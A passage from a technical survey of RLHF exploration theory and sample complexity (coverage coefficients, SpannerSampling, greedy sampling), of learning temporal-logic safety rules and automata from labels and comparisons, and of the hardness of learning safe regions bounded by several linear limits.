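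Wu and Sun measure performance by regret, the total reward lost over T rounds by not using the best policy. A lower threshold reduces regret but leads to more questions. Counting only the dependence on T, a threshold of 0.03 over a million rounds gives a regret of about 32,000 with 1,000 questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 reduces the regret to about 1,000, but the bound then allows a question in every round. A theorem by Sekhari and colleagues implies that no algorithm can improve this trade-off as T grows.

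The other factors are polynomial in d but very large. With ten features and five steps, one term of the regret bound exceeds 10¹⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since each round adds at most ten points of regret here, the bound gives no information for the first hundred trillion rounds. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on these factors may be loose. Still, the theorem shows that an algorithm can in principle combine low regret, polynomial time and few questions, which earlier methods had not achieved even for small tables.

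Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also add noise to the reward weights, but they assume a solver that finds a near-optimal policy for any reward in polynomial time. Their method therefore doesn't need linear transitions, though like Wang and colleagues' interface, it is only as fast as the solver it uses. Its regret bound grows with d^(3/2) instead of Wu and Sun's d³, which is about 30 times larger when d = 10.

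Their second algorithm collects behaviours in batches and uses experimental design, a branch of statistics, to decide which pairs to show people. It repeatedly adds the pair that most increases the determinant of V, and stops once the determinant reaches the value it would have if every pair were asked about once. Suppose V starts at twice the identity matrix, and a batch contains 99 pairs with z = (1, 0) and one with z = (0, 1). Asking about each pair once gives a determinant of 101 × 3 = 303. Alternating between the two kinds gives 17 × 18 = 306 after 31 questions. But about half of these questions are about the single pair with z = (0, 1), so the saving again depends on getting independent answers to a repeated question.

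The number of batches grows only with d·log T, and people can judge all the pairs in a batch at the same time. In the worst case, the method still needs about as many questions as rounds to keep regret near √T. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The method matched standard reinforcement learning on the true reward and needed far fewer comparisons than their versions without experimental design. The simulator's reward function supplied the preferences, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with preferences from real people.

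They also write that neither Wu and Sun nor Wang and colleagues solved the problem of actively selecting questions. This understates what both earlier methods do, since they skip questions whose answers they can already predict.

### Learning through a sampling oracle

These methods don't transfer easily to language models. Wu and Sun's planner compares the available actions one by one, which is impossible when each action is a whole response, because nobody can list all the possible responses. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues rely on the solver to handle this problem. But a language model can still generate sample responses with little compute.

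*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) builds a theory on this fact. For a prompt with starting model μ and penalty weight β, it considers policies of the form

π_θ(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(θ·φ(y)/β),

where φ(y) contains d features of the response y. If the true reward is linear with weights θ\*, then π_θ\* is the best policy under the KL penalty. Training only the last layer of a model is closely related to choosing θ, although a policy that writes token by token can't always reproduce π_θ.

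The learner doesn't know the features or the starting probabilities in advance. It can only call a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and a weight vector θ and returns one response drawn from π_θ together with its features. A weaker oracle samples only from the starting model, which corresponds to θ = 0. The learner can then request a numerical reward for a response. Foster and colleagues count rewards and sampling calls separately because a human judgment usually costs much more than a generated response. Running time is at least the number of sampling calls, since each call takes at least one step.

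A policy's coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between its probability for a response and the starting model's. For the best policy π\*,

C = max π\*(y)/μ(y),

where the maximum is over all prompts and responses. In the earlier example with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the largest ratio is 0.53/0.2, so C is about 2.6. Suppose instead that a single response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of one in a million, and all others have a reward of 0. With β = 0.05, the best policy almost always gives the good response, and C is about a million. With β = 0.1, the stronger penalty keeps its probability at 2%, and C is about 22,000. In general C is at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards.

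Online DPO, the version of DPO that collects new comparisons as it trains, explores passively. It fits a policy, draws two responses from it, gets feedback on both and refits. This takes only two sampling calls per labelled pair, but Tengyang Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that the number of labels it needs can be as large as C. If good responses are rare, the policy keeps producing ordinary ones for people to judge.

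Xie and colleagues' own method, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses typical of the starting model, pushing the policy towards unfamiliar ones. When the feedback consists of reward scores, XPO needs only about d²/ε² labels, no matter how poor the coverage is. But the added term is concave, so the loss is no longer convex, and they left open whether an efficient algorithm can minimise it.

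### Why coverage limits computation

XPO's guarantee shows that good coverage isn't necessary for learning from few labels. Foster and colleagues prove that it is necessary for learning quickly. With rewards between 0 and 1, any algorithm that works on all problems with a coverage coefficient of at most C must either ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses or make a number of sampling calls of order

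min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}.

For β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the first two terms are both about 22,000, so the bound is C whenever C is below that.

The proof uses an example with one good response among a huge number of candidates. The starting model produces the good response with probability about 1/C and otherwise produces a response with a reward of 0. The good response's feature vector is θ\*, an unknown direction in d dimensions, and all other responses have feature vectors of zero. The learner can sample from the starting model until it finds the good response, which takes about C calls. It can also guess a θ that makes the good response more likely, but nothing it observes before finding that response reveals the direction of θ\*. A guess raises the probability by more than a factor of e only if its inner product with θ\* exceeds β, and a random direction meets this condition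 with probability at most exp(−β²d/2).

This theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption, because it bounds the number of calls to an oracle. But it applies only to learners that access the model through sampling, so it doesn't cover a developer who already knows what a good response looks like and could write one herself. The oracle also returns responses without their probabilities, and Foster and colleagues say that lower bounds may be harder to prove for learners that can see those probabilities.

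### The SpannerSampling algorithm

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few labels, and the number of sampling calls it makes grows linearly with C and polynomially with the other quantities. It uses only samples from the starting model and has two phases.

In the first phase, it builds a small set of informative pairs, called a spanner:

1. Take a new prompt and draw many pairs of responses from the starting model.
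2. For each pair, compute the uncertainty √(zᵀV⁻¹z) and discard the pair if this is below a threshold.
3. When a pair exceeds the threshold, get the rewards of both responses, add zzᵀ to V and move on to the next prompt.

Discarded pairs require computation but no human effort. The number of labelled pairs stays below a polynomial in d and the inverse of the threshold, even if the algorithm examines billions of pairs. Drawing more pairs per prompt makes the spanner more likely to cover the directions that matter for the best policy, including those that appear only in rare responses.

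The second phase fills in what the spanner missed. Each round consists of the following steps.

1. Fit the weights θ to all the reward differences collected so far by least squares.
2. Take a new prompt and draw a response y₂ from the starting model.
3. Draw a response y₁ with probability proportional to μ(y₁) · exp(f/β), where f is the estimated reward difference between y₁ and y₂. If the spanner leaves this difference too uncertain, set f to zero.
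4. Get the rewards of both responses and add them to the data.

The output is a policy chosen at random from those used to draw y₁ in the different rounds.

Setting uncertain differences to zero limits how many responses the algorithm has to draw from the starting model. Otherwise, an error in θ could give some rare response a very large estimated reward, and sampling from a policy that favoured this response might take far more than C draws. With the uncertain differences set to zero, the algorithm can use rejection sampling, which takes on the order of C attempts for most prompts. It draws a response from the starting model, accepts it with a probability proportional to exp(f/β), and repeats until it accepts one.

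The algorithm needs about R²d²/(β · min(ε, β)) rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms, and this number doesn't depend on C. With R = 1, d = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it needs 20,000 rewards. The bound on sampling calls is the square of the number of rewards, multiplied by C·R²/β². If C is 1,000, the bound is 4 × 10¹³ calls, which would take more than a year at a million calls a second. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better polynomial bound is possible. Their algorithm also takes C as an input. A developer wouldn't normally know C, but she could use the larger value exp(R/β) instead.

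After training, the final policy still generates responses by sampling from the starting model, whose weights are unchanged, and rejecting most of the samples. Each response to a user therefore takes on the order of C samples as well.

### Why exploring with trained policies isn't enough

It would be simpler to put the exploration into the training loss, as XPO does, and then label whatever the trained policy produces. Foster and colleagues prove that this can't work efficiently in general. They call a method proper if it draws every response that it asks about from some policy π_θ in the class. Under the randomized exponential time hypothesis, no proper method can meet both of these requirements on all problems of this kind:

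- the number of labels is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ;
- the running time and the number of sampling calls are polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

When rewards lie in a range of width 1, the coverage coefficient C is at most exp(1/β), so the second requirement already allows running time polynomial in C. SpannerSampling meets both requirements.

The proof uses the problem of setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy as many "and" conditions in a list as possible. Each condition becomes a response, and the best setting becomes the hidden weight vector θ\*. The proof also adds a null response, whose reward gives no information about θ\*. Any policy π_θ produces the null response almost every time unless θ encodes a setting that satisfies many of the conditions. Finding such a θ means approximately solving the original problem, which takes too long if the hypothesis is true.

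A proper method has to request labels for whatever responses its policy produces, so it would use almost all of a polynomial number of labels on the null response. SpannerSampling can filter responses before people judge them, so it can draw the null response thousands of times, discard it without requesting a label, and use its labels on other responses. A developer who samples many responses and selects some for labelling isn't using a proper method in this sense either, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

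The definition restricts the policies used for exploration but not the final output, unlike proper learning as defined earlier, which restricts the output. The theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient method that explores by filtering and then outputs an ordinary policy from the class. It does show that, if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can carry out XPO efficiently on every problem with policies of this form.

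Foster and colleagues' model uses reward scores, but their algorithm extends to comparisons with one change, replacing the least-squares fit with the logistic loss. The number of labels then grows by a factor of exp(R), which is about 150 when rewards span R = 5 points. The hardness of learning from exact scores also carries over to comparisons, because a learner with exact scores could use them to generate Bradley-Terry comparisons, so learning from comparisons alone is at least as hard.

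### Exploring one token at a time

C can be huge for long responses. If the best policy doubles the probability of the right token at each of 53 positions, it multiplies the probability of the whole response by 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose running time depends on the largest ratio for a single token, which here is only 2. It works backwards from the last position and collects informative partial responses that the model can continue.

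The algorithm assumes that the best policy's choice of each token has the same exponential form, with weights on features of the text so far. A linear reward doesn't guarantee this, because the soft value function from the previous section may not be linear in the available features. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept whose polynomial factors are much worse than SpannerSampling's.

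### Greedy sampling under a penalty

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* seems to contradict the need for deliberate exploration. In each round of its online algorithm, the learner draws one response from the policy that is best under its current estimate and another from the starting model. A person compares them, and the learner refits its estimate by maximum likelihood. The algorithm adds no noise and no bonus for unfamiliar responses, yet its regret over T rounds grows only with log T, both when answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and when no reward function reproduces the preferences. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14, while √T is 1,000.

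The √T lower bound that Wu and Sun cite still holds, because it applies to regret measured in reward alone, whereas greedy sampling's regret is measured in reward minus the KL penalty. With the penalty, a small error in the estimated reward adds only about the square of that error to the regret.

The penalty also makes the policy explore, because it keeps every response's probability within the bounded factor described earlier. With preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 and β = 0.5, a response that the starting model produces 1% of the time keeps a probability of at least 0.14%, so the policy keeps sampling it. With β = 0.1, the minimum is less than one in two million. The 1% response still appears regularly as the second response in a pair, which comes from the starting model. But neither the policy nor the starting model helps much with exploring a response that the starting model almost never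 produces.

The regret bound for general preferences therefore contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 7 for β = 0.5 and 22,000 for β = 0.1. Greedy sampling is a proper method in Foster and colleagues' sense, but the exponential factor makes its bound consistent with their theorem, which rules out only proper methods whose label count is polynomial in 1/β.

Their lower bound on sampling calls also explains why a factor of this kind must appear. Greedy sampling draws two responses for each comparison, so on the problem with one hidden response, the number of comparisons it needs is at least half the minimum number of sampling calls. The table compares the methods for policies of the form π_θ and rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

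| Method | Labels | Sampling calls | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Can be as many as C | Two per labelled pair | Polynomial in each round |
| XPO | d²/ε² | Two per labelled pair | Not polynomial on every problem, under the hypothesis |
| SpannerSampling | d²/(β · min(ε, β)) | C times a polynomial | Polynomial in C and the other quantities |
| Greedy sampling | Bound contains exp(1/β) | Two per comparison | Not covered by the theorem |

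A developer can use greedy sampling if the penalty is strong, without having to choose which responses people should compare. If the penalty is weak, she can reduce the number of labels by generating many responses and showing people only the informative ones. However, the number she has to generate still depends on how often the starting model produces a good response.

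## Learning safety rules as logical formulas and automata

Many safety rules are about the order of events. A warehouse robot, for example, might have to obey the rule "after an alarm, no movement until reset". Suppose its log records one event per step: an alarm, a move, a reset or a wait. A sequence of these events is a trace. A person with this rule in mind labels six traces.

| Allowed | Forbidden |
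|---|---|
| move, move | alarm, move |
| alarm, wait | alarm, wait, move |
| alarm, reset, move | alarm, reset, alarm, move |

The learner must recover the rule from labels like these. Developers often want the rule as a finite automaton or a temporal logic formula, because people can read both and software can check a system against either.

### One rule in two notations

A finite automaton reads a trace one event at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. It allows the trace if the automaton ends in an accepting state. The alarm rule needs three states, two of which, "normal" and "alarmed", are accepting.

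| Current state | Alarm | Move | Reset | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | alarmed | normal | normal | normal |
| Alarmed | alarmed | violated | normal | alarmed |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not":

- X p: p holds at the next step;
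- F p: p holds now or at some later step;
- G p: p holds now and at every later step;
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it;
- p W q ("weak until"): the same, except that q may never come, in which case p must hold to the end.

In this notation the alarm rule has seven symbols:

G(alarm → (¬move W reset)).

The choice between W and U matters. With U, the formula would forbid "alarm, wait", because no reset follows the alarm.

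### Why the learner looks for the smallest rule

Fitting the labels is easy if size doesn't matter. An automaton with one state for each prefix of an allowed trace, plus a trap state for everything else, fits the six traces with eight states. It allows only the three traces labelled "allowed" and forbids all others, including a trace of a single move. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes a formula that does much the same by listing how each allowed trace differs from each forbidden one, and notes that such a formula overfits and is hard to read.

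The standard task is therefore to find the smallest automaton or formula that fits. The finite-class bound shows why small formulas generalise. A formula with k symbols is a tree with k nodes, and *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) bounds the number of tree shapes by 4ᵏ. With four events and nine operators as node labels, there are at most 52ᵏ formulas. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 650 random traces are enough for the bound to apply to any seven-symbol formula that fits them, and each further symbol adds about 79 traces. A formula that lists its examples grows by at least one symbol with every new trace, so there are never enough traces for the bound to apply to it.

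The smallest automaton that fits the labels can still encode the wrong rule. A two-state automaton labels all six traces correctly if it starts in the accepting state, every move switches its state, an alarm leads to the accepting state, a reset leads to the rejecting state and a wait changes nothing. But it wrongly forbids a single move when there has been no alarm, and wrongly allows "alarm, move, move". If the person also labels "move" as allowed, no two-state automaton fits. Even then, some three-state automata that fit all seven labels treat a wait like an alarm, because in every labelled trace that contains a wait, an alarm comes first.

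### Hardness for automata

E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled traces is NP-hard. In 1993 Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that approximating the smallest automaton is also hard. If it has k states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding an automaton that fits the traces with at most kᶜ states, for any fixed exponent c, unless P = NP.

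Learning from random labelled traces alone remains hard even when improper learning is allowed, because Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic hardness result covers finite automata.

### Hardness for temporal formulas

Mascle and colleagues studied whether fitting formulas is easier than fitting automata. They considered every logic that combines some of X, F, G, "and" and "or", without negation or "until". The table gives the complexity of finding the smallest formula when the set of possible events is fixed.

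| The logic contains | Complexity |
|---|---|
| X with "and", or X with "or" | NP-complete, even with two events |
| F with "and" | NP-complete, even with three events |
| G with "or" | NP-complete, even with three events |
| None of these pairs | Polynomial |

The last row includes the logic with only F and "or", but learning formulas in that logic also becomes NP-complete if the number of events can grow with the data. The proof uses the hitting set problem. For example, a safety team might have several incident reports that each list some warning signs, and want to monitor as few signs as possible while covering at least one from every report. Suppose three reports list signs 1 and 2, signs 2 and 3, and signs 3 and 4, respectively. Each report becomes an allowed trace, with sign i at step i if the report lists it and a blank otherwise.

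| Trace | Label |
|---|---|
| sign 1, sign 2, blank, blank | allowed |
| blank, sign 2, sign 3, blank | allowed |
| blank, blank, sign 3, sign 4 | allowed |
| blank, blank, blank, blank | forbidden |

Signs 2 and 3 cover every report, so the four-symbol formula F(sign 2 ∨ sign 3) separates the traces. In general, k signs that cover every report give a separating formula with 2k symbols.

Conversely, a formula with 2k symbols can contain at most k events, because joining them takes nearly as many operators. If it contained no sign from some report, the blank would be the only event in that report's trace that also appeared in the formula. Since the formula has no negation and the forbidden trace has a blank at every step, any such formula that accepted the report's trace would also accept the forbidden one. Any fitting formula must therefore contain a sign from every report, so a fast way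 to find the shortest formula would solve the hitting set problem.

This construction fails when formulas may use negation, because the three-symbol formula F(¬blank) separates the traces however many reports there are. The results for F with "and" and for G with "or" still hold when formulas may negate events. For X with "and", a polynomial-time algorithm finds a formula at most three times as long as the shortest.

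The alarm rule uses a weak until, which these logics lack. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) proves hardness for the full logic, including negation and until. Every trace in the construction repeats a single step forever, so temporal operators don't help separate the traces. The difficulty comes entirely from choosing which propositions to join with "or", as it did for the lists of checks.

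### Limiting the number of binary operators

The alarm formula has only two binary operators, → and W, each of which joins two parts of the formula. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) shows that if the number of binary operators is fixed in advance, the smallest LTL formula can be found in polynomial time.

This is plausible because long chains of the remaining operators simplify. On infinite traces, FFp is equivalent to Fp, and GFGp is equivalent to FGp. Any chain of X, F and G therefore reduces to some number of X's followed by at most two other operators. That leaves polynomially many different formulas to try, although the exponent grows with the number of binary operators allowed.

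The same restriction helps less in richer logics. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes systems whose future can branch, and each of its temporal operators specifies whether something holds on every possible continuation or on at least one. A chain of k "next" operators therefore has 2ᵏ versions. Bordais and colleagues find that learning CTL formulas remains NP-complete with "next" but takes polynomial time without it. They also find that learning formulas of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what groups of agents can bring about, remains NP-complete in most of the cases they study. A rule such as "the two robots together can always avoid a collision" may therefore be harder to learn than the alarm rule, even if both are equally short.

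### Searching with a constraint solver

Neider and Roy describe how most practical tools search for a formula despite the hardness. Starting with n = 1, the tool encodes the search for a formula of size n that fits all the traces as a satisfiability problem and passes it to a solver. It increases n by one until the solver finds a solution, which gives a smallest formula. Solvers are often fast on problems of moderate size, but their worst-case running time is exponential. The hardness theorems imply that, unless P = NP, every exact method takes superpolynomial time on some samples.

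One wrong label can make this method return a much longer formula, with an exception for the mislabeled trace. Gaglione and colleagues therefore use a solver to find a formula that agrees with as many labels as possible. Forbidden traces may also be too dangerous to collect, as with medical devices. If only allowed traces are available, the smallest formula that fits them is "true", which forbids nothing. Roy and colleagues instead consider the fitting formulas up to a size limit and look for one with no stricter alternative among them.

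### Learning by asking about chosen traces

Fitting becomes much easier if the learner can choose the traces. Dana Angluin's algorithm L\*, published in 1987, uses two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular trace is allowed. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is right or returns a trace that the automaton labels wrongly.

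For example, L\* learns the rule "no trace may end with an alarm that nobody has reset", where alarms and resets are the only events.

1. It asks about the empty trace (allowed), "alarm" (forbidden) and "reset" (allowed).
2. "Alarm" has a different label from the empty trace, so it must lead to a new state. L\* asks what happens after it: "alarm, alarm" is forbidden and "alarm, reset" is allowed.
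3. Both answers match states that it already has. L\* therefore proposes an automaton with two states, in which an alarm always leads to the rejecting state and a reset to the accepting one.
4. The teacher confirms that it is right.

This takes five membership queries and one equivalence query. The three-state alarm rule takes more, because two of its states have the same label. The empty trace and all four single events are allowed, so L\* first proposes an automaton that allows everything. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample "alarm, move". This counterexample shows that the empty trace and "alarm" lead to different states, since a move is allowed after the first and forbidden after the second. L\* then adds a column to its table for the label of each trace followed by a move. The completed table contains labels for 23 traces, and the second proposal is correct.

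In general, L\* needs at most as many equivalence queries as the automaton has states. The number of membership queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of states, the number of events and the length of the longest counterexample. This is consistent with Gold's theorem, which is about learning from a fixed sample. Such a sample leaves blanks in the table, and the hard part is filling them in so that as few states as possible remain, which L\* avoids by asking the teacher for the missing entries.

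L\* relies on every answer being correct, since one wrong label can make it add a state that the correct automaton doesn't have. If a person has an independent 5% chance of answering each question wrong, the chance that all 23 labels are right is only 31%.

### Replacing labels with comparisons

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L\* to learn from comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, learns an automaton in which each state is labelled with a verdict from an ordered set, such as "safe", "risky", "dangerous" and "fatal". The teacher compares two traces and may call them equal.

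1. REMAP puts an unknown value in each cell of the table instead of a label.
2. It sorts the traces by asking for comparisons. Traces judged equal share one unknown, and the other answers put the unknowns in order.
3. It extends the table as L\* does until it can read off states and transitions.
4. A constraint solver gives each unknown a verdict that respects the order.
5. REMAP makes an equivalence query. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample together with its correct verdict.

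REMAP needs at most n + v − 1 equivalence queries for n states and v possible verdicts. If no counterexample has more than m steps, it needs on the order of mn²·ln(mn²) comparisons. In experiments, it used about 0.21·N·ln N comparisons for a table of N traces, or about 1,460 for 1,000 traces. L\* would have needed 1,000 labels for the same traces.

These bounds apply to the number of questions, not the solver's running time. The solver, Z3, can take exponential time on hard problems, but the problem REMAP gives it is easy. The variables form a single ranked list and a few have known verdicts, so a program could assign the rest in one pass through the list.

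REMAP's assumption about people is more restrictive, because the teacher has to call two traces equal whenever they deserve the same verdict. Someone asked to compare "move, move" with "alarm, wait" may prefer the first because the robot gets some work done, even though both are safe. REMAP would treat that preference as a difference in verdict. The experiments don't test this assumption, since a program answered every question consistently. They covered 14 tasks, such as fetching coffee and mail, in two simulated grid worlds. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP always found the right automaton.

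### Mixing labels and comparisons

*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) allows preferences between traces with the same label. It assumes only that preferences are membership-respecting, meaning that nobody prefers a forbidden trace to an allowed one. So if a person prefers trace y to trace x, and x is allowed, then y must be allowed too.

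Comparisons alone can't determine the rule under this assumption, because a rule that allows everything and a rule that forbids everything are both consistent with any set of preferences. But comparisons can make each label more informative. For example, if a person has ranked 1,000 traces without ties, binary search can find the boundary between forbidden and allowed traces with about ten labels.

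The method of Shah and colleagues repeatedly generates candidate automata that fit the answers so far, then looks for a question that would eliminate many of them. It chooses between asking for a label and asking for a comparison based on how much effort each takes and how useful each has been. A solver finds the candidates, and this time its problem is hard. It must decide which beginnings of traces lead to the same state, which is a form of graph colouring, as in Pitt and Valiant's proof for three lists, and includes Gold's problem as a special case. Shah and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the method finishes after finitely many questions, but they give no bound on the number. If answers contradict each other, the solver identifies a conflicting set and the method drops it.

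In one experiment, a simulated robot had to learn to visit a dryer between water and a charging station. L\* needed 11 labels. The mixed method needed fewer labels once it treated a label as four times as burdensome as a comparison, though it asked more questions in total.

Shah and colleagues also tested seven small automata known as the Tomita languages, again with simulated answers. The table shows results for three of them, counting each label as eight comparisons. Both methods used the same number of equivalence queries, which are not included in the totals.

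| Language | Labels without comparisons | Labels with comparisons | Comparisons | Cost without comparisons | Cost with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

Comparisons reduced the effort required for five of the seven languages, halving it for language 5, but increased it for languages 4 and 7. For a family of rules generalising language 4, they also became less useful as the number of states grew. Going from three states to six increased the number of comparisons from 34 to 219 and the number of labels from 5 to 24.

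### Can a person answer an equivalence query?

All three methods rely on equivalence queries for their guarantees. To answer one, a person has to judge whether an automaton is correct on infinitely many traces and find an error if there is one. Someone who could do this reliably could probably have written the automaton herself. Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that exact equivalence queries may be infeasible when the learner and teacher don't share a notation, and Shah and colleagues say such queries are often impractical.

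The usual substitute is a round of random tests. The person labels traces drawn from some distribution D, and the learner treats any trace that the automaton gets wrong as a counterexample. If there is none, it stops. For REMAP, Hsiung and colleagues prove that this gives a PAC guarantee if the kth round has at least

(ln(1/δ) + k·ln 2) / ε

traces. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first round has 106 traces and the fourth has 148. The alarm rule needs at most four rounds, or 508 tests in total, compared with 23 labels in the L\* table. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the total to about 25,000. In the REMAP experiments, the learned automaton was more often exactly right when each round contained more tests.

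The guarantee depends on D. Suppose D is the robot's normal operation, and only one trace in 10,000 contains an alarm. The first automaton that L\* proposes allows everything. There is a 99% chance that none of the 106 test traces contains an alarm, in which case the automaton passes and the learner stops. The automaton's error rate is at most 0.01%, well within ε, but it contains no rule about alarms. A developer can avoid this by testing mostly on traces with alarms, but only if she knows in advance that alarms matter.

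### Can finitely many traces identify a rule?

A person could also try to choose a set of labelled traces that only the intended rule fits. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) determines which logics allow this for all their formulas. For finite traces and at least two propositions, only six maximal sets of operators do. None of the six contains "until", and none contains both "and" and "or".

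A logic fails their test if even one of its formulas has no identifying set, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the alarm rule has one. The longest of the six labelled traces has four steps, so the formula "the alarm rule holds, or the trace has more than four steps", which LTL can express with a chain of X's, fits all six labels. But it also allows "alarm, wait, wait, wait, move", which the rule forbids. The same construction works for any longer list of examples if the cutoff is raised to the length of the longest trace, so no finite set of examples can identify the alarm rule within full LTL.

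ten Cate and colleagues propose using patterns as examples, with parts that may repeat any number of times. One pattern covers every violation of the alarm rule: any events, then an alarm, any number of events other than a reset, a move, and any events. The allowed traces are harder to cover. They can contain many cycles of alarm and reset, each with any number of waits, and the obvious pattern for this has a repetition inside a repetition, which their definition excludes. They prove that patterns can identify every formula in a logic with "and", "or" and a version of F that looks only at later steps. They believe, but haven't proved, that patterns don't suffice for full LTL.

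Ordinary traces can be enough if the person knows how the learner chooses among the rules that fit. Suppose the learner tries formulas in a fixed order, shortest first, and returns the first that fits. Only finitely many formulas come before the alarm rule, so the person needs at most one trace to rule out each wrong one, and further correct labels won't change the result. The learner never reaches the formula with the exception for long traces, because it is longer than the alarm rule. But the number of traces may be exponential in the formula's length, and the learner has to find the shortest fitting formula, which is NP-hard in general.

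For automata, such a set can be much smaller, with a total length polynomial in the number of states. In 1992, José Oncina and Pedro García published a polynomial-time algorithm that returns the right automaton whenever the sample contains a suitable set. Gold's theorem still holds, because an arbitrary sample may not contain one.

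## Learning safe regions from labels and demonstrations

Other safety rules limit quantities, such as a warehouse robot's maximum speed, maximum grip force and minimum distance from people. If each behaviour is a point whose coordinates are its features, the behaviours that meet every limit form a region, and the learner has to find the region's boundary.

A safe region differs from a reward because good performance elsewhere can't make up for a violation. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large penalty can't always replace a limit. Suppose a robot is allowed to take a short cut past a busy doorway on at most 10% of its trips. The short cut is worth 1 point per trip on one task and 10 points on another, and the best permitted policy on both tasks takes it on exactly 10% of trips. On the first task, the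 robot always takes the short cut if the penalty for each use is below 1 point, and never takes it if the penalty is above 1 point. At exactly 1 point, every frequency scores the same, including those above 10%. The second task would need a penalty of exactly 10 points, so no single penalty works for both.

### Several limits at once

If every limit is linear, of the form w·x ≤ b, the safe region is an intersection of halfspaces. Two halfspaces are much harder to fit than one, as in the three-unit neural network, because the labels don't show which limit each unsafe behaviour breaks. If they did, the learner could fit each limit separately, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign 100 unsafe behaviours to two limits.

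*On Hardness of Learning Intersection of Two Halfspaces* (Khot and Saket, 2008) proves that, even when two linear limits label every point correctly, no polynomial-time algorithm that must output a combination of a fixed number of halfspaces can guarantee labeling noticeably more than half of the points correctly, unless NP = RP. This holds however the halfspaces are combined. But the safe region in the paper's hard cases is a slab, −c ≤ r·x ≤ c, or equivalently (r·x)² ≤ c². A learner that may use products of features can therefore use linear programming to find a quadratic rule that fits the labels. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2024) reports that it was still open whether an improper learner, which may output any kind of rule, can efficiently learn two limits under every distribution.

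For many limits, there is strong evidence that no polynomial-time learner succeeds, whatever form its hypothesis takes. In *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov prove that a polynomial-time algorithm for PAC-learning intersections of nᶜ halfspaces in n dimensions, for any constant c > 0, would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n basis vectors, and the problem is to find its shortest nonzero vector, given that every vector pointing in a different direction is longer by a factor of about n^1.5. With c = 1/2, the theorem covers 100 limits on 10,000 features.

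The proof adapts Kearns and Valiant's argument about an eavesdropper who uses the public key to make her own training examples. The cryptosystem's decryption function is too complicated for an intersection of halfspaces to compute on all inputs, so Klivans and Sherstov choose a distribution of examples on which an intersection can compute it.

Tiegel uses a construction that is easier to picture. Along one hidden direction w, safe and unsafe points lie in alternating thin layers, and in every other direction the points are ordinary Gaussian noise. A learner that doesn't know w sees almost no pattern. If an unsafe layer runs from a to b, the condition

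(w·x − a)(w·x − b) > 0

excludes that layer and nothing else. This condition is quadratic in x, but it becomes linear once the features include all squares and products. One linear limit per unsafe layer is therefore enough to fit the labels. With this construction, learning takes more than polynomial time whenever the number of limits grows faster than log N, where N is the number of features. A modified construction uses conditions of higher degree, so that one condition can exclude several layers, and this lowers the threshold to log log N. That is a very slow rate, since log log N is about 2.6 for a million features. The price is a stronger assumption, that even quantum computers need exponential time for two standard lattice problems.

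Learning is easier when the data meet certain conditions. Khot and Saket cite efficient algorithms for learning a constant number of halfspaces when the points are distributed uniformly on a ball or on the corners of a cube, and others for data in which every point lies some distance from every boundary. A developer might meet the second condition by labelling only clear cases, but she would then learn little about where the boundaries are.

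### Mixing behaviours known to be safe

Lindner and colleagues avoid the search for the limits altogether. Their learner receives safe demonstrations from people who may be pursuing different, unknown goals, and no unsafe examples. It represents each demonstrated policy by a vector f, the expected total of each feature over a run. Suppose policies A and B both respect a limit w·f ≤ b. For any λ between 0 and 1,

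w·(λf(A) + (1 − λ)f(B)) = λ w·f(A) + (1 − λ) w·f(B)
≤ λb + (1 − λ)b = b.

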